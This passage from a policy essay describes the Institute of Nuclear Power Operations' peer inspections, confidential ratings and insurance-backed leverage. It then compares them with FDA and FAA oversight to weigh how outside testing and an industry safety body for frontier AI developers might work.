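After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the companies that ran American nuclear plants realized that one badly run plant could turn the public against all of them. Before the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every US nuclear operator joined.

Members' dues fund the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, it sends each plant a team of INPO employees and experienced people on loan from other operators. The team watches the plant's staff at work, interviews them and examines maintenance and training. Because many team members run similar plants, they can recognize bad habits that a list of legal requirements would miss. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

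INPO gives the ratings to the plant's management and shares them at closed meetings of the industry's chief executives, but doesn't make them public. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how embarrassing it was for an executive to get a poor rating in front of the others. Secrecy probably makes plant staff more candid with inspectors, but people who live near a plant can't find out how its peers rate it.

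They can't get the documents through the government, either. INPO voluntarily gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) its reports on safety incidents on condition that the commission keep them confidential. A public-interest group sued for the reports, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could withhold them because INPO did not normally release such material to the public. AI developers could make a similar argument about what they voluntarily give government testers.

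INPO can't fine an operator or close a plant, but its ratings have financial consequences. Operators insure their plants through a mutual company they own, which requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Federal rules require operators to carry property insurance, so leaving INPO could put a plant's license at risk. Federal law also makes operators share the cost of a major accident at any plant. If the damage exceeds the first layer of insurance, each operator can owe more than $100 million per reactor.

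The NRC backs up this system by licensing the plants, keeping its own inspectors at them and shutting them down if necessary. Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, is the best-known case of the two bodies' pressure working together. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years without getting lasting change. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that control-room operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's top executives left in 1988. INPO's criticism had become much harder to ignore because the closed plant was earning nothing.

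American plants have run far more reliably since the early 1980s, with many fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Peer inspection has also missed serious faults. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The corrosion had gone on for years without INPO or the NRC catching it.

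### How closely AI resembles these industries

The three regulators have legal power that AI testers lack. Drug companies pay the FDA's fees because they can't sell a new drug without its approval. An AI developer needs no such approval, so it could stop paying into a voluntary fund if it disliked the results. There are also few AI developers to share the cost. The FDA collected annual fees on 2,781 drug products in fiscal 2025. If six frontier developers paid equal shares into a testing fund and one left, the fund would lose a sixth of its income.

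A deadline is easier to copy than a fee, and the US government already has one for AI. Trump's June order allows up to 30 days for a review. The drug studies suggest that officials should record when each review ends and what happens to the model afterward, to see whether models they clear on the last day cause more problems later.

Aviation also has far more settled standards than AI. When an aircraft has a feature that existing standards don't cover, the FAA can write "special conditions" for it, and Elias reports that fast-changing flight software has made these more common. The delegated system failed on MCAS, which was a new use of software in an old design. AI examiners would face missing standards all the time, because developers and agencies are still working out what a good test is. Without a clear standard, an examiner has to rely on judgment, which is harder to defend against a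 supervisor who wants to release the product.

Boeing's representatives most resemble the checking teams inside AI companies, because both work for the company they check. Unlike AI safety staff, Boeing's representatives formally acted for the government, but this did not protect them well enough. The embedded evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised are in a better position, because an outside organization pays them and can withdraw them. But they could have the same communication problems. Boeing's managers stood between its examiners and the FAA, and OpenAI's agreement with Apollo lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm some of what its employees tell evaluators.

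INPO is the closest model for the safety standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to start in early 2027. The three companies could copy its peer inspections fairly easily, and their engineers would understand one another's systems better than most outsiders would. The companies would find it harder to reproduce the insurance, the shared liability and the regulator.

AI developers also compete much more directly than nuclear operators did. In 1979 most nuclear operators were local monopolies, so an operator lost little by showing a visitor from another state how it ran its plant. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill wanted the oil industry to create something like INPO, but recognized that oil companies were more protective of their technology and more worried about competition law. AI developers have both problems. An inspector on loan from OpenAI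 who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would return knowing a good deal about Anthropic's next model.
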